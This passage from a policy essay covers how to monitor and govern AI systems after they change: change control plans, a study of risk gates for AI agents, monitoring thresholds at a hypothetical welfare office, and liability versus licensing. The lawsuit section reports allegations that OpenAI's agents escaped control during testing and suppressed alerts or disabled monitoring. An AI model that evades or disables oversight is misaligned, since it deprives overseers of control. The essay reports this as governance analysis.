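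The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the manufacturer's plan list the changes it intends to make, describe how it will develop, test and introduce each one, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and if it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again. Other changes can still require a new application, and the guidance includes a flowchart for working out which ones do (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

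The makers of Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, have updated it under such a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the new version had to reach the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it correctly clears). The developers had to test it on patients whose data they had not used in training, and compare it with the old version in subgroups so that a better average could not hide a worse result for one group.

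Few manufacturers use these plans. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, identified 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which only 43 (5.4%) had one. The share may be growing. *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026), by the consultancy Innolitics, counted 12 references to a plan among the 86 AI devices authorised between April and June 2026 (14%), though its counting method may differ.

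Many manufacturers seem to go back to the FDA for new versions instead. *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* found 1,614 entries on the FDA's list of AI devices in October 2026 but about 1,195 distinct devices, because new versions of a device get their own entries. Dabek and colleagues think manufacturers are missing an opportunity, but do not know what deters them.

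Outsiders see less of the plans than the FDA does. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 72% of the 43 plans had public information on the list of changes, the testing methods, the impact assessment and how the manufacturer would notify users. Among the plans that covered notification, 70% relied on changes to the label or instructions and only 30% on writing to users directly, so a hospital could easily miss a change to its software.

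Nobody has yet shown whether devices with change plans are safer or more dangerous than others. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 AI devices, of which manufacturers recalled 43 (4.8%), half of those within 458 days of approval. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical study and 7.8% for those without. But the study ended in August 2024, when very few devices had a change plan, and its published breakdown does not show them separately.

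Even a direct comparison would prove little at present. At the average recall rate, about two of the 43 devices in Dabek's study would be recalled. If the plans had no effect on safety, there would be a 12% chance of no recalls, so an absence of recalls would be weak evidence that the plans improve safety.

The FDA's approach works because a regulator reads the plan and can refuse it. A welfare office has no such regulator, but it could put a similar plan in its contract. The contract could let the provider retrain the software every quarter, as long as each new version did at least as well as the old one on 2,000 past claims that the office had kept back for testing. Adding a new type of data, such as claimants' travel records, would require a new impact assessment. The office would have to replace the test claims from time to time so that they reflected current types of fraud.

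### What old records can show

An operator can also try to use its own records to predict how a change would affect a running system. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how much operators can learn this way about AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves in many steps. In the paper's main example, a second AI model scores each of the agent's actions for risk, but the system lets every action through. The operator is considering adding a gate that blocks actions with high risk scores.

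The operator checks each recorded run against the new rule, step by step, until reaching an action the gate would have blocked. If there is no such action, the recorded outcome stands. If the gate would have ended the run, the operator counts the task as failed, includes any harm the agent had already done, and assumes no further harm. But if the gate would have refused the action and let the agent try something else, the operator cannot tell from the records what the agent would have tried, because it had never been refused an action.

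Let q be the share of runs that the records show to be harmful under the new rule, and m the share they leave open. The harm rate must then lie between two limits:

q ≤ harm rate ≤ q + m

Zhao and colleagues tested this with 7,200 recorded runs of an agent that typed commands into an isolated computer. They defined harm as breaking a stated rule, and would approve a gate only if the harm rate was at most 25% and the agent still completed at least 37% of its tasks. Based on the records, the harm rate could be anywhere from 24.4% to 34.5% with the first gate, and from 10.0% to 45.1% with the second, stricter one. Both ranges extend above and below the 25% limit, so the records alone were not enough to decide whether to approve either gate.

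The team had also saved the state of the computer before every high-scoring action, so they could restart the open runs from the moment of the refusal and see what the agent did. This gave estimates of 27.9% for the first gate and 15.8% for the second. In full live runs, the rates were 28.8% and 16.5%. Both methods led the team to reject the first gate and approve the second, and the restarts needed half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to settle both decisions.

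If the team had used a simpler method that treated every refusal as the end of the run, they would have estimated the first gate's harm rate at 24.45% and wrongly approved the gate.

The records also need the right details. In a test with 300 runs, if the log recorded when each harm happened, the team could certify that a gate that ends runs would keep harm below 6.4%. If the log recorded only whether harm happened, the lowest limit they could certify was 15.9%, because they could not tell whether the gate would have acted in time. An operator has to decide what to record before it knows which change it will want to make.

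The welfare office could apply the same reasoning to its fraud scores. It flags 10,000 claims a year, of which 3,000 are honest. If it decides to flag only the 6,000 highest scores, it can look up how many of those claims were honest. If it decides to flag 16,000, it has no findings for the extra 6,000, so anywhere from 3,000 to 9,000 of the flagged claims (19% to 56%) could be honest. The office could investigate 200 of the extra claims, chosen at random, without stopping anyone's payment. If 120 of them were honest, the honest share of all 16,000 would likely be between 39% and 44%.

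All these estimates assume that nothing else changes. Zhao and colleagues list a tool, the software that runs the model and "a model behind a fixed name" among the things that someone might change without saying so. The office's records would then describe an agent the office no longer uses. The team gave a new model the inputs from 99 recorded runs of the old one. The new model reproduced none of the runs, while the old model reproduced all of them. The team could not determine any part of the new model's risk from the records and would have had to start again with new runs.

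A provider can make this assumption false without intending to deceive anyone. CERRE describes how providers commonly test an update by giving it to randomly chosen users while the rest stay on the current version. If an office's caseworkers were in such a test, its records would mix results from two systems.

Agents may also behave differently when they know about a change. When Zhao and colleagues mentioned the gate in the agent's instructions, the agent gave up in 181 of 400 runs, more often than the earlier records predicted. They also found a problem like the one in the hospital example. An agent that took over another's work broke the rules in 11.5% of live runs. The rate was 17.8% in a test that started the agent from a clean computer, but about 11.8% when it started from the first agent's saved work.

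Zhao and colleagues used only one family of models, in a simulated setting, with agents that weren't trying to avoid detection. They could also restart a run as often as they liked. An office can restore a computer to an earlier state, but it can't reverse everything that has happened to a claimant, so this method suits changes that the office can test before they affect anyone.

### Counting failures against use

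Once a change is live, the operator needs to know the system's failure rate, not just the number of failures. If upheld complaints rise from 20 to 40 a month while the number of flagged claims also doubles, the system is no less reliable than before.

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with driverless cars. The US road safety agency collects reports of crashes that involve automated driving, but a company whose cars drive more will report more crashes, and several reports may describe the same crash. California required companies testing these cars to report the miles driven and each time the automated system disengaged. Companies chose different roads and conditions, so even a low rate of disengagements per mile could reflect an easy route instead of a good system.

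The best studies compare crashes with miles driven in similar places. Lin and colleagues cite one that covers 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo cars without a human driver. That is too few to show a difference in severe crashes, which takes hundreds of millions of miles. The study also relied on Waymo's own staff, because the company had the mileage data.

Lin and colleagues want evaluators to decide what they are measuring, for whom and compared with what before they interpret the data. A dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, shows what can happen otherwise. As Vadlamani and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool was unfair to Black defendants because it more often wrongly labelled them as likely to reoffend. The developer replied that it was fair because a given score meant the same thing for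 each group. The two sides defined fairness differently, so more data could not have settled the argument.

Operators also need to record what people use a system for. In Buenos Aires, the city's face recognition system was legally restricted to finding fugitives. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that court-ordered examinations found that users had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list. A monthly comparison of the searches with the list would have revealed this, but a monthly error rate would not, because every match could have been correct.

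### A trigger for the welfare office

The office can use all this to decide when to reassess the system. In its impact assessment, it predicted that 30% of flagged claims would be honest. The software flags about 830 claims a month, and a caseworker investigates each one. But caseworkers who have seen a high score may find fraud because they expect to, so each month the office picks 200 flagged claims at random for a second caseworker to examine without seeing the score or the first caseworker's finding.

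If the prediction is right, the second caseworker will find 60 honest claims on average, but the number will vary by chance from month to month. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of that variation, is

√(200 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 6.5

The office wants few false alarms, so it sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the expected number, at 60 + 2.33 × 6.5 ≈ 75.1, which it rounds up to 76. If the true share is still 30%, a sample will reach 76 by chance in about 1% of months, which gives an 11% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A threshold of 71 would catch problems sooner, but it would give a false alarm in nearly half of all years, and staff might soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

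The table shows the chance of an alarm in any one month if the share of honest claims rises. Each threshold gives a false alarm in about 1% of months.

| Claims examined each month | Alarm at | Share rises to 35% | Share rises to 40% | Share rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 23 honest | 7% | 23% | 76% |
| 200 | 76 honest | 21% | 74% | over 99% |
| 400 | 142 honest | 44% | 97% | over 99% |

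With 200 claims a month, the office would usually notice a rise to 40% within two months, but noticing a rise to 35% would take about five months on average. If that is too slow for the office, it can also add up the results every quarter and raise the alarm at 207 honest claims out of 600, which would catch a rise to 35% in 62% of quarters.

The office decides in advance what it will do if the count reaches 76. Within two working days, it starts paying flagged claims until a caseworker has checked the file, instead of suspending them. It asks the provider for a list of every change in the past three months and examines another 200 claims. If the second sample also reaches 76, the office goes back to the previous version of the software and redoes the parts of the impact assessment that relied on the 30% figure. If not, it records a probable false alarm and resumes suspending payments on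 flagged claims. The office can take the first step before it knows what went wrong because that step costs little and is easy to reverse.

A rise in the share of flagged claims that are honest may reflect a fall in fraud rather than a change in the software. The original figures would fit a caseload with 10,000 fraudulent claims out of 200,000, of which the software flags 7,000, along with 3,000 of the 190,000 honest ones. If fraud then fell by half and the software worked exactly as before, it would flag 3,500 fraudulent claims and about 3,080 honest ones. The honest share would rise from 30% to 47%, although only about 80 more honest claims were flagged. The office should therefore track both the share and the number of honest claims flagged. Galdon Clavell and Magaard found in their own evaluations that developers' performance claims can collapse once an auditor accounts for how common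 the predicted event is.

A citywide figure can also hide a problem in one district. If the 200 claims come equally from ten districts, each district has only 20, and the office would expect six of those to be honest. With a similar tolerance for false alarms, it could not raise an alarm about a district until it found 12 honest claims there, or 60%. Even with that threshold, checking all ten districts every month would carry a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year. An office that suspects the software treats one district badly should take a larger sample there.

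Like the office's other records, the sample leaves out missed fraud and people who have stopped claiming.

### Money, access and time

If each second examination takes two hours, the office needs 400 hours a month, or about two and a half full-time caseworkers. A large city could probably afford that, but a small town might not. If forty offices used the same software, each could spend 20 hours a month re-examining ten claims, and sharing the results would give them a combined sample of 400. They would quickly notice an update that made the software worse everywhere, but not a problem confined to one office.

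An office might save money by having an AI model do the second examination. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which discusses AI models as judges of medical systems, cites early evidence that judges from different model families share some errors. It adds that someone has to separate changes in the judge from changes in the system. If the judge's provider updates it in March, a rise in that month's figures could come from the judge or the system. The paper reports that the FDA asked how to evaluate such an AI supervisor in a 2026 discussion paper, so even the regulator with the most experience of planned changes has not settled this. The office could have a caseworker recheck some of the AI's findings each month, though this would use up part of the saving.

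Even a well-funded office cannot keep an assessment up to date if it cannot find out what the provider has changed. Brecker and colleagues conclude that changing AI systems need continuous assessment, but that assessors can do this only to a limited extent. Outsiders have even less access. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe how Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that matches people's records across databases, but was refused access. Amnesty had to publish its method and human rights findings without the audit.

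The office could ask for a contract that requires the provider to give notice of changes, put a version number on every output, and keep the old version available for a few months. It can also check for changes itself by giving the chatbot the same 100 old letters every week and comparing the summaries. The chatbot's answers vary even when the system hasn't changed, so one different summary means little. But if the chatbot mentioned claimants' illnesses in 95 summaries last week and 70 this week, the office should ask the provider what happened.

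Even with full access and enough staff, the office learns about harm only after it has begun. Suppose the software gets worse on 1 January, so that 40% of flagged claims are honest instead of 30%. Each month, 83 more honest people lose their payments than before. If caseworkers finish checking the January sample by the middle of February, about 125 extra people will have lost their payments by then, and the sample has a one-in-four chance of not triggering the alarm.

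The office can reduce that number by introducing each new version gradually. The chance of an alarm depends almost entirely on how many claims the caseworkers examine, not on how many the software processes. If the office tries the new version on a quarter of its claims, the new version will flag about 208 a month. Caseworkers can examine 200 of those and have the same chance of detecting the problem, while about 21 extra people lose payments each month instead of 83. This follows Collingridge's advice with little drawback except a slower launch.

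The office can pay arrears and perhaps compensation to people whose payments stopped, but other harms can't be undone. When Grok made a sexual image of a child, perfect monitoring could have recorded it and might have prevented the next one, but the child could not get the image back once other people had copied it. If a single failure is unacceptable, an operator has to base its trigger on near misses, such as harmful requests that got past every safeguard except the last. An operator whose system has only one safeguard gets no such warning.

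## Would liability, licensing or bans work better?

Adam Thierer, an American technology policy analyst, would mostly do without advance studies of a technology's effects. In his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone can make a strong case that a particular one will do serious harm. In his view, if something goes wrong, courts can apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination, negligence and defective products. He objects to prior restraint, or rules that require permission first, because he thinks officials who plan around the worst case also prevent good outcomes that nobody predicted.

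The forecasting record partly supports him. Experts who misjudge what AI will do can miss its benefits as easily as its harms, and a claimant won't know to complain if she never gets software that would have found money she was owed. But making companies pay for harm afterwards does not remove the need for foresight. Although a court can look back at what happened, a company takes care in advance only if it sees the harm coming. The threat of a lawsuit therefore doesn't protect people from harms that nobody foresaw, though they may get compensation afterwards.

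### When the threat of a lawsuit works

Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compared lawsuits and regulation as ways to control risk. He considered who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability works well for ordinary accidents, but that serious hazards to health or the environment call for regulation.

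Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) turns part of this into a formula. A company chooses its spending on care, x, to minimise

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the company spends more, h is the harm if one happens, q is the chance that someone sues, and y is the value of the company's assets. Society bears all of h, so the company takes too little care if victims might not sue or if the harm could exceed the company's assets.

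In most respects, liability is a good fit for software that screens job applicants. The employer and the provider know far more about the software than a regulator does, and most employers could afford to compensate the people they wrongly reject. The weakness of liability here is that few of those people may sue. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people a year, each of whom loses $5,000 in wages, and a $500,000 safeguard would halve that number. The safeguard would save applicants $2.5 million. But if only 2% of the people wrongly rejected sue and win, it would save the employer just $50,000 in damages, so the employer has no financial reason to buy it.

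Few rejected applicants sue, because they know that an employer turned them down but not why. If the software passes 30% of men and only 20% of equally qualified women, no single woman can see the difference. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains that liability has an advantage when victims naturally see how harm occurs, and that regulation may have one when finding out takes an official effort. One remedy he describes is to divide the damages by the chance that the injurer has to pay. If that chance were 2%, the employer would owe $250,000 for each $5,000 loss. A court would struggle to set that figure, because it would have to know how many wrongly rejected applicants never sued.

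A collective lawsuit can avoid this problem because a few applicants can sue on behalf of many. In May 2025, a federal judge in California allowed older applicants to pursue an age discrimination claim collectively against Workday, which sells hiring software. Colorado's new duty to tell people when an automated tool has materially influenced a decision could also help, because applicants can't challenge software they don't know about.

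Lawsuits are expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But Shavell (2012) notes in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that these costs arise only after harm, while regulators ordinarily check compliance whether or not anyone has been harmed. If tens of thousands of employers use hiring software, inspecting them all could easily cost more than suing the worst offenders.

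A leading general-purpose model is almost the opposite case. Only a handful of companies make one, so inspecting them costs little compared with the harm they could do. They are also easy to find and sue, at least when the harm can be traced to a model. The main obstacle to liability is that they may not be able to pay for all the damage. Suppose a model could contribute to a disaster costing $1 trillion, and its developer owns $50 billion. A safeguard that cuts the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.5% is worth $5 billion a year to society, but at most $250 million a year to the developer, even if the developer is certain to be sued.

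Insurance could help if insurers can see how careful a developer is and set premiums accordingly. If they can't, Shavell warns, full cover would severely weaken the incentive to take care. An insurer would also have to make much the same forecast as an assessor, with no past AI disasters of that size to base it on.

Developers know the most about their own models, which favours liability. But a regulator that tests several companies' models might notice a danger common to all of them. Shavell extended his analysis to cover this situation and found that companies that underestimate a risk known only to the regulator take too little care, even if they can pay damages in full and their victims are certain to sue.

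His main conclusion is that governments should generally use both. If a regulator cannot tell how risky each company is, it has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for some and too lax for others. Liability can push the riskier companies to do more than the standard requires, so the regulator can lower the standard.

The table applies his model to two equally common types of company, using invented figures. An accident costs $400,000 at a small company and $10 million at a large one. A company that spends x hundred thousand dollars on care has a 1/(1 + x) chance of an accident. Both types can pay the full cost of an accident, and the totals leave out legal costs.

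| Rule | Small company spends | Large company spends | Care plus expected harm, for one of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal spending | $100,000 | $900,000 | $2.20 million |
| One standard, no liability | $620,000 | $620,000 | $2.68 million |
| Liability alone, 64% chance of a lawsuit | $60,000 | $700,000 | $2.26 million |
| Standard and liability, 64% chance | $100,000 | $700,000 | $2.25 million |
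| Liability alone, 9% chance of a lawsuit | $0 | $200,000 | $3.93 million |
| Standard and liability, 9% chance | $620,000 | $620,000 | $2.68 million |

When lawsuits are likely, they produce nearly all of the effect, and the standard only makes the small company a little more careful. If they are unlikely, liability alone is the worst rule in the table, and combining it with the standard is no better than the standard alone. Hiring software probably belongs with the 9% rows until applicants can more easily find out why an employer rejected them.

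### California's case against OpenAI

California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in is a current test of liability for a leading developer. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, filed it on 16 November 2026. He accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). He wants the court to prohibit the practices, restore money that people and organisations lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he considers risky.

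In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. His task is easier than an assessor's would have been in June, because he knows what happened and can work backwards to the warnings OpenAI missed. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident.

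A leading AI developer can evidently expect to be sued. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* describes a suit with ten counts, including negligence, product liability and public nuisance. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states sued the company on one day in October, and that private plaintiffs filed another five complaints at about the same time. The eight states' complaints are mostly about harm to ChatGPT's users, such as dangerous medical advice.

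Lawsuits are much less likely over incidents that outsiders never hear about. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. Hugging Face could detect an attack on its own servers, but if an agent escapes and does no visible damage, there is no victim to sue. The developer could still learn just as much from that failure.

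The size of the penalty depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. The two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them if it counted 80 losses of control, a trivial sum for OpenAI, but $5 billion if it counted a million misled users. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than either sum. But the judge would then be setting safety rules for a single company and would have to predict whether they would work.

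OpenAI had paused some training and added monitoring well before Bonta sued. It may have acted partly because it expected lawsuits, but the embarrassment of the break-in could also explain these steps.

### Permission before launch

Law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale propose reversing Thierer's presumption in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2023), so that a high-risk system is unlawful until its provider has shown that it is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate and correctable. They would start with the largest companies' most troubling uses, perhaps systems that affect over a million people, and make each justification or a summary of it public. They see licences as an addition to lawsuits, audits and fines.

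Malgieri and Pasquale doubt that fines are enough, because a company can treat a small fine as a cost of doing business, and they think money cannot make up for some wrongs. They also argue that a late ban can hurt people. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked Replika, an app that offers AI companions, and then ChatGPT. Malgieri and Pasquale think the authority was right to act but report that many users were distressed to lose systems they had come to depend on. This dependence fits Collingridge's account of entrenchment, and a licensing requirement could have prevented it by making each provider answer questions before it had any users.

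An authority can also license a system for one purpose and refuse it for another. Malgieri and Pasquale describe research in which machine learning detected tiny tremors in the mouse movements of people who had searched Bing for information about Parkinson's disease. An authority could let doctors use this technique to diagnose the disease early, but refuse a licence to an insurer that wanted to turn away people with tremors.

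However, a licensing authority needs much the same forecasts as an impact assessor. To decide whether fraud software will treat claimants fairly, it must predict how caseworkers will use the scores and how new benefit rules will affect them. Malgieri and Pasquale respond to several objections, including those about weak regulators and free speech, but not to this one.

Licensing would change what happens when a system's effects are uncertain. Article 27 of the AI Act lets the welfare office launch the software with an uncertain forecast. A licensing rule would make it wait for better evidence. Waiting would protect claimants from bad software, but it would also delay good software. The authority would have to decide how much evidence is enough. Under the 3/n bound, showing that a system fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure.

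Some of the proposed requirements don't require a forecast. An inspector can check today whether a credit model uses applicants' religion or whether a customer can get a mistake corrected.

Licences go out of date as systems change, just as assessments do. Malgieri and Pasquale suggest audits and renewals, mainly to catch companies that abandon their promises. They also cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT became much worse at identifying prime numbers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor noticed that the study had tested ChatGPT only on prime numbers. A model that switched its usual guess from "prime" to "not prime" would appear to have lost an ability it never had. Licensing officials would have to settle disputes like this whenever a provider updated a model.

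### Banning a known harm

Regulators can enforce a ban without predicting what each system will do. The Digital Omnibus, which postponed Article 27, also banned AI tools for making sexual images of real people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. Regulators don't need to estimate how often these tools will cause harm, because their intended use is harmful.

But legislators had to learn about the harm first. An app called DeepNude was already turning photographs of women into fake nudes in 2019. The ban came more than seven years later, and about a year after users of X began doing the same with Grok. A ban therefore can't help against harms that nobody has imagined yet.

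Bans are harder to apply to tools with many uses. An ordinary image editor that can change someone's jacket may also be able to make them appear naked. Banning every such editor would remove a lot of harmless software. If regulators allow editors with good safeguards, they have to predict how often users will get past those safeguards, which is the kind of forecast the ban was supposed to avoid.

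Malgieri and Pasquale prefer licensing facial recognition to banning it completely, for a similar reason. They would consider allowing a specialised database of terrorists' faces, but not using the same technology to find benefit fraud.

### Preparing for surprises

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which is society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it, over attempts to keep capable models out of the wrong hands. They argue that developers cannot reliably stop misuse by controlling the model, because the model often lacks the context to recognise it. For example, a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user wants to advertise a product or steal passwords. An email filter is better placed to stop the theft.

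The welfare office could follow this advice by making emergency payments to anyone whose benefits have been stopped for a week. In the earlier example, 3,000 honest people each went six weeks without money. If the emergency payments matched their benefits, they would go a total of 3,000 weeks without money instead of 18,000, whether the cause was the software, a caseworker or a new rule. But dishonest claimants could apply too. If all 7,000 did, they would receive 35,000 weeks of payments, not much less than the 42,000 they would get if the office never suspended anyone before checking.

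Lawsuits would be useless after a disaster from which humanity could not recover. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that humanity cannot handle threats to its existence by trial and error, because it would have no chance to learn from the error. People who fear that AI could help someone start a devastating pandemic, or could escape human control, give the same reason for restricting dangerous models before release.

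The two sides disagree largely about how likely these disasters are and how well defences would work, both of which are forecasts. Some defences are worth having whichever side is right. Faster vaccine production, for example, would also save lives in a natural pandemic. A defence useful only against a particular AI danger is harder to justify without an estimate of how likely that danger is.

### Assessments in court

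An impact assessment can make liability work better. In a negligence case, a court has to decide how much care the company should have taken. Shavell points out that this requires knowing how care affects risk, whereas under strict liability, where the company pays however careful it was, the court only needs to observe the harm. An assessment can provide some of the knowledge a negligence case requires, because it records what the company knew and which safeguards it considered. Rejected job applicants could use one to show that an employer had known its software was biased.

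Liability gives a company a reason to assess carefully, since fixing a fault is usually cheaper than paying for the harm. But it also gives the company a reason to put less in writing. Boone reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies and cites the company's own disclosure that its agents had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Another company's lawyers might conclude from this that a vague assessment is safer than a frank one.

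Legislators could counter this by letting courts treat a missing or plainly inadequate assessment as evidence of negligence. Malgieri and Pasquale mention a related idea in the European Parliament, that courts would presume the user of an AI system was at fault unless the user proved otherwise. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI liability law. If legislators instead exempted every company that completed an assessment from liability, companies would have more reason to finish the paperwork than to reduce the harm.

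Assessors can also question how much a risky system is used, which negligence law does little to limit. A company that has taken due care doesn't pay for the harm it still causes, so, as Shavell explains, it has too little reason to limit how much of a risky activity it carries out. If the welfare office runs its fraud software carefully, negligence law gives it no reason to use the software on 20,000 claims instead of 200,000. An assessor can ask whether the office needs to use it on 200,000 claims, or at all.

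## What would make an assessment more than a formality?

The welfare office could use its impact assessment to ask whether it needs the fraud software, but it probably won't, because the staff who choose the questions work for the managers who want the software. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) argues that whoever has power over an assessment decides what counts as an "impact", so the assessment can omit serious harms.

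### Impacts and harms

Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* describes an impact as an effect that the parties have agreed to measure, which stands in for the harm people actually suffer. It gives the example of hiring software that makes more mistakes about one sex than the other. The difference in error rates is the impact, and the harm is that someone unfairly misses out on a job. Similarly, a welfare office might record six weeks of suspended payments as an impact and never learn that a tenant lost her flat as a result.

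Some of these stand-ins are poor. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, commissioned software to help officials choose which reports of child abuse to investigate in person. Metcalf and colleagues recount political scientist Virginia Eubanks's objection that the software predicts whether someone will report the child again and whether officials will take the child into foster care. Neither is the same as abuse. If officials have treated poor families more harshly in the past, the software learns to predict that treatment.

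Facebook's assessment of its role in Myanmar is a more extreme case. Critics accused the company of playing a key part in a conflict that drove 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. In 2018 it had a consultancy, Business for Social Responsibility, assess how its platform had affected human rights in Myanmar. The consultants listed effects on rights such as security and privacy. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the consultants mentioned genocide twice, both times in connection with something helpful Facebook had done or could do, and did not mention the refugee crisis. Facebook did remove accounts belonging to Myanmar's military leaders, partly because of the assessment and partly because of public pressure. But it had commissioned the study after the violence, and it alone decided how to act on the findings.

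Metcalf and colleagues think an assessment creates accountability only if it goes to a forum that can order changes or provide a remedy. Without such a forum, a company can gradually define for itself what a vague legal duty means, until a duty to assess impacts only requires the company to confirm that it has done so.

They also describe a circular problem, which they call the assessor's regress. The office does an assessment to find the harms, but to judge whether the assessment was good enough, it would already have to know which harms exist. They hope that regulators, companies, outside investigators and affected people can break the circle by agreeing on what to include.

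A claimant and a finance minister may never agree on how much an unpaid week matters, but a forum with authority can hear them both and then decide. That seems a more realistic way out of the regress than consensus.

### What companies' own records are worth

Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, is more hopeful about a law that makes companies assess their own systems. Such a law is meant to get designers to think about social effects while the system is still easy to change, and to leave a record of what they decided and why. Selbst thinks assessments are most useful when outsiders can't discover a system's effects and the people who could have too little reason to try. He believes this describes AI well, and since the companies have the knowledge, they will have to do much of the work.

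He doesn't expect every company to do it willingly, and he thinks the first purpose will succeed only at companies that want to do more than comply. But a regulator can learn from the records even if only some companies take the duty seriously, and can later use what it learns to write more specific rules.

A record is useful for this only if it contains reasons, so Selbst wants open-ended questions. The version of Canada's questionnaire that he examined asked who had collected the training data and offered a menu of answers. If a hiring tool later turns out to be biased, a ticked menu option reveals very little. An explanation of why the team chose that data, and what else it considered, might show where the mistake began. Fixed questions can also miss the main issue. Selbst cites a satirical paper in which an algorithm that selects elderly people to be turned into food passes several audit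 checklists as fair, accountable and transparent.

Selbst and Metcalf disagree about who needs to see the assessment and what should follow from it. Selbst would accept companies reporting privately to a regulator, because publication might make them write more vaguely to protect trade secrets and avoid criticism. Metcalf and colleagues think private reporting weakens accountability, and they want affected people to help decide what the assessment covers. The disagreement is limited, since Selbst also wants minimum standards that a regulator can enforce and warns that secrecy makes it easier for companies to capture the regulator.

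Selbst's argument is strong for future policy, but his optimism about partial compliance is less convincing because the companies that write frank assessments are probably the careful ones. A regulator with 30 frank assessments and 70 evasive ones would learn a lot about how careful companies work and little about the systems most likely to hurt people. A better rule in five years also does nothing for a claimant whose payments stop this month. She needs the kind of forum Metcalf and colleagues describe.

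### A duty to study and nothing more

American environmental law offers more than fifty years of evidence on what a duty to study can achieve without a duty to act on the results. The Supreme Court case *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a proposed ski resort on Sandy Butte, an unspoilt mountain in Washington State. The Forest Service compared five options, from no resort at all to one with 16 lifts and room for 10,500 skiers. It expected new building in the valley to pollute the air and shrink a mule deer herd's winter range. It also listed ways to limit the damage, such as restricting wood stoves, but many of these were up to the county or the state.

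An appeals court ruled that before the Forest Service could issue a permit for the resort, it needed a complete plan for limiting the damage and, if it could not predict the effect on the deer, a worst-case analysis. The Supreme Court rejected both requirements. The Forest Service had to discuss safeguards, but it did not have to adopt any or ensure that anyone else did. It could lawfully have approved the resort even if it expected the whole herd to die, because the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". By the same reasoning, a welfare office could satisfy a duty to assess by describing an appeals service that another department runs and has not agreed to fund.

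The justices nevertheless thought the procedure was "almost certain to affect" what agencies decide, because officials would notice problems before committing money and publication would let others comment. In *NEPA Alive and Well*, Mandelker was encouraged by the decision because he thought the Court had clearly endorsed the law, even though the environmental groups lost. No one built the downhill resort, though delay and money troubles probably mattered at least as much as the impact statement.

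For decades, lower courts gave the procedure some force by cancelling approvals when they found an impact statement inadequate. The Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) weakened that threat. Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin. The federal railway board held six public meetings, received more than 1,900 comments and wrote an impact statement of over 3,600 pages. The statement noted that the line could lead to more drilling in Utah and more refining on the Gulf Coast, but did not fully analyse either. An appeals court cancelled the board's approval because of those omissions.

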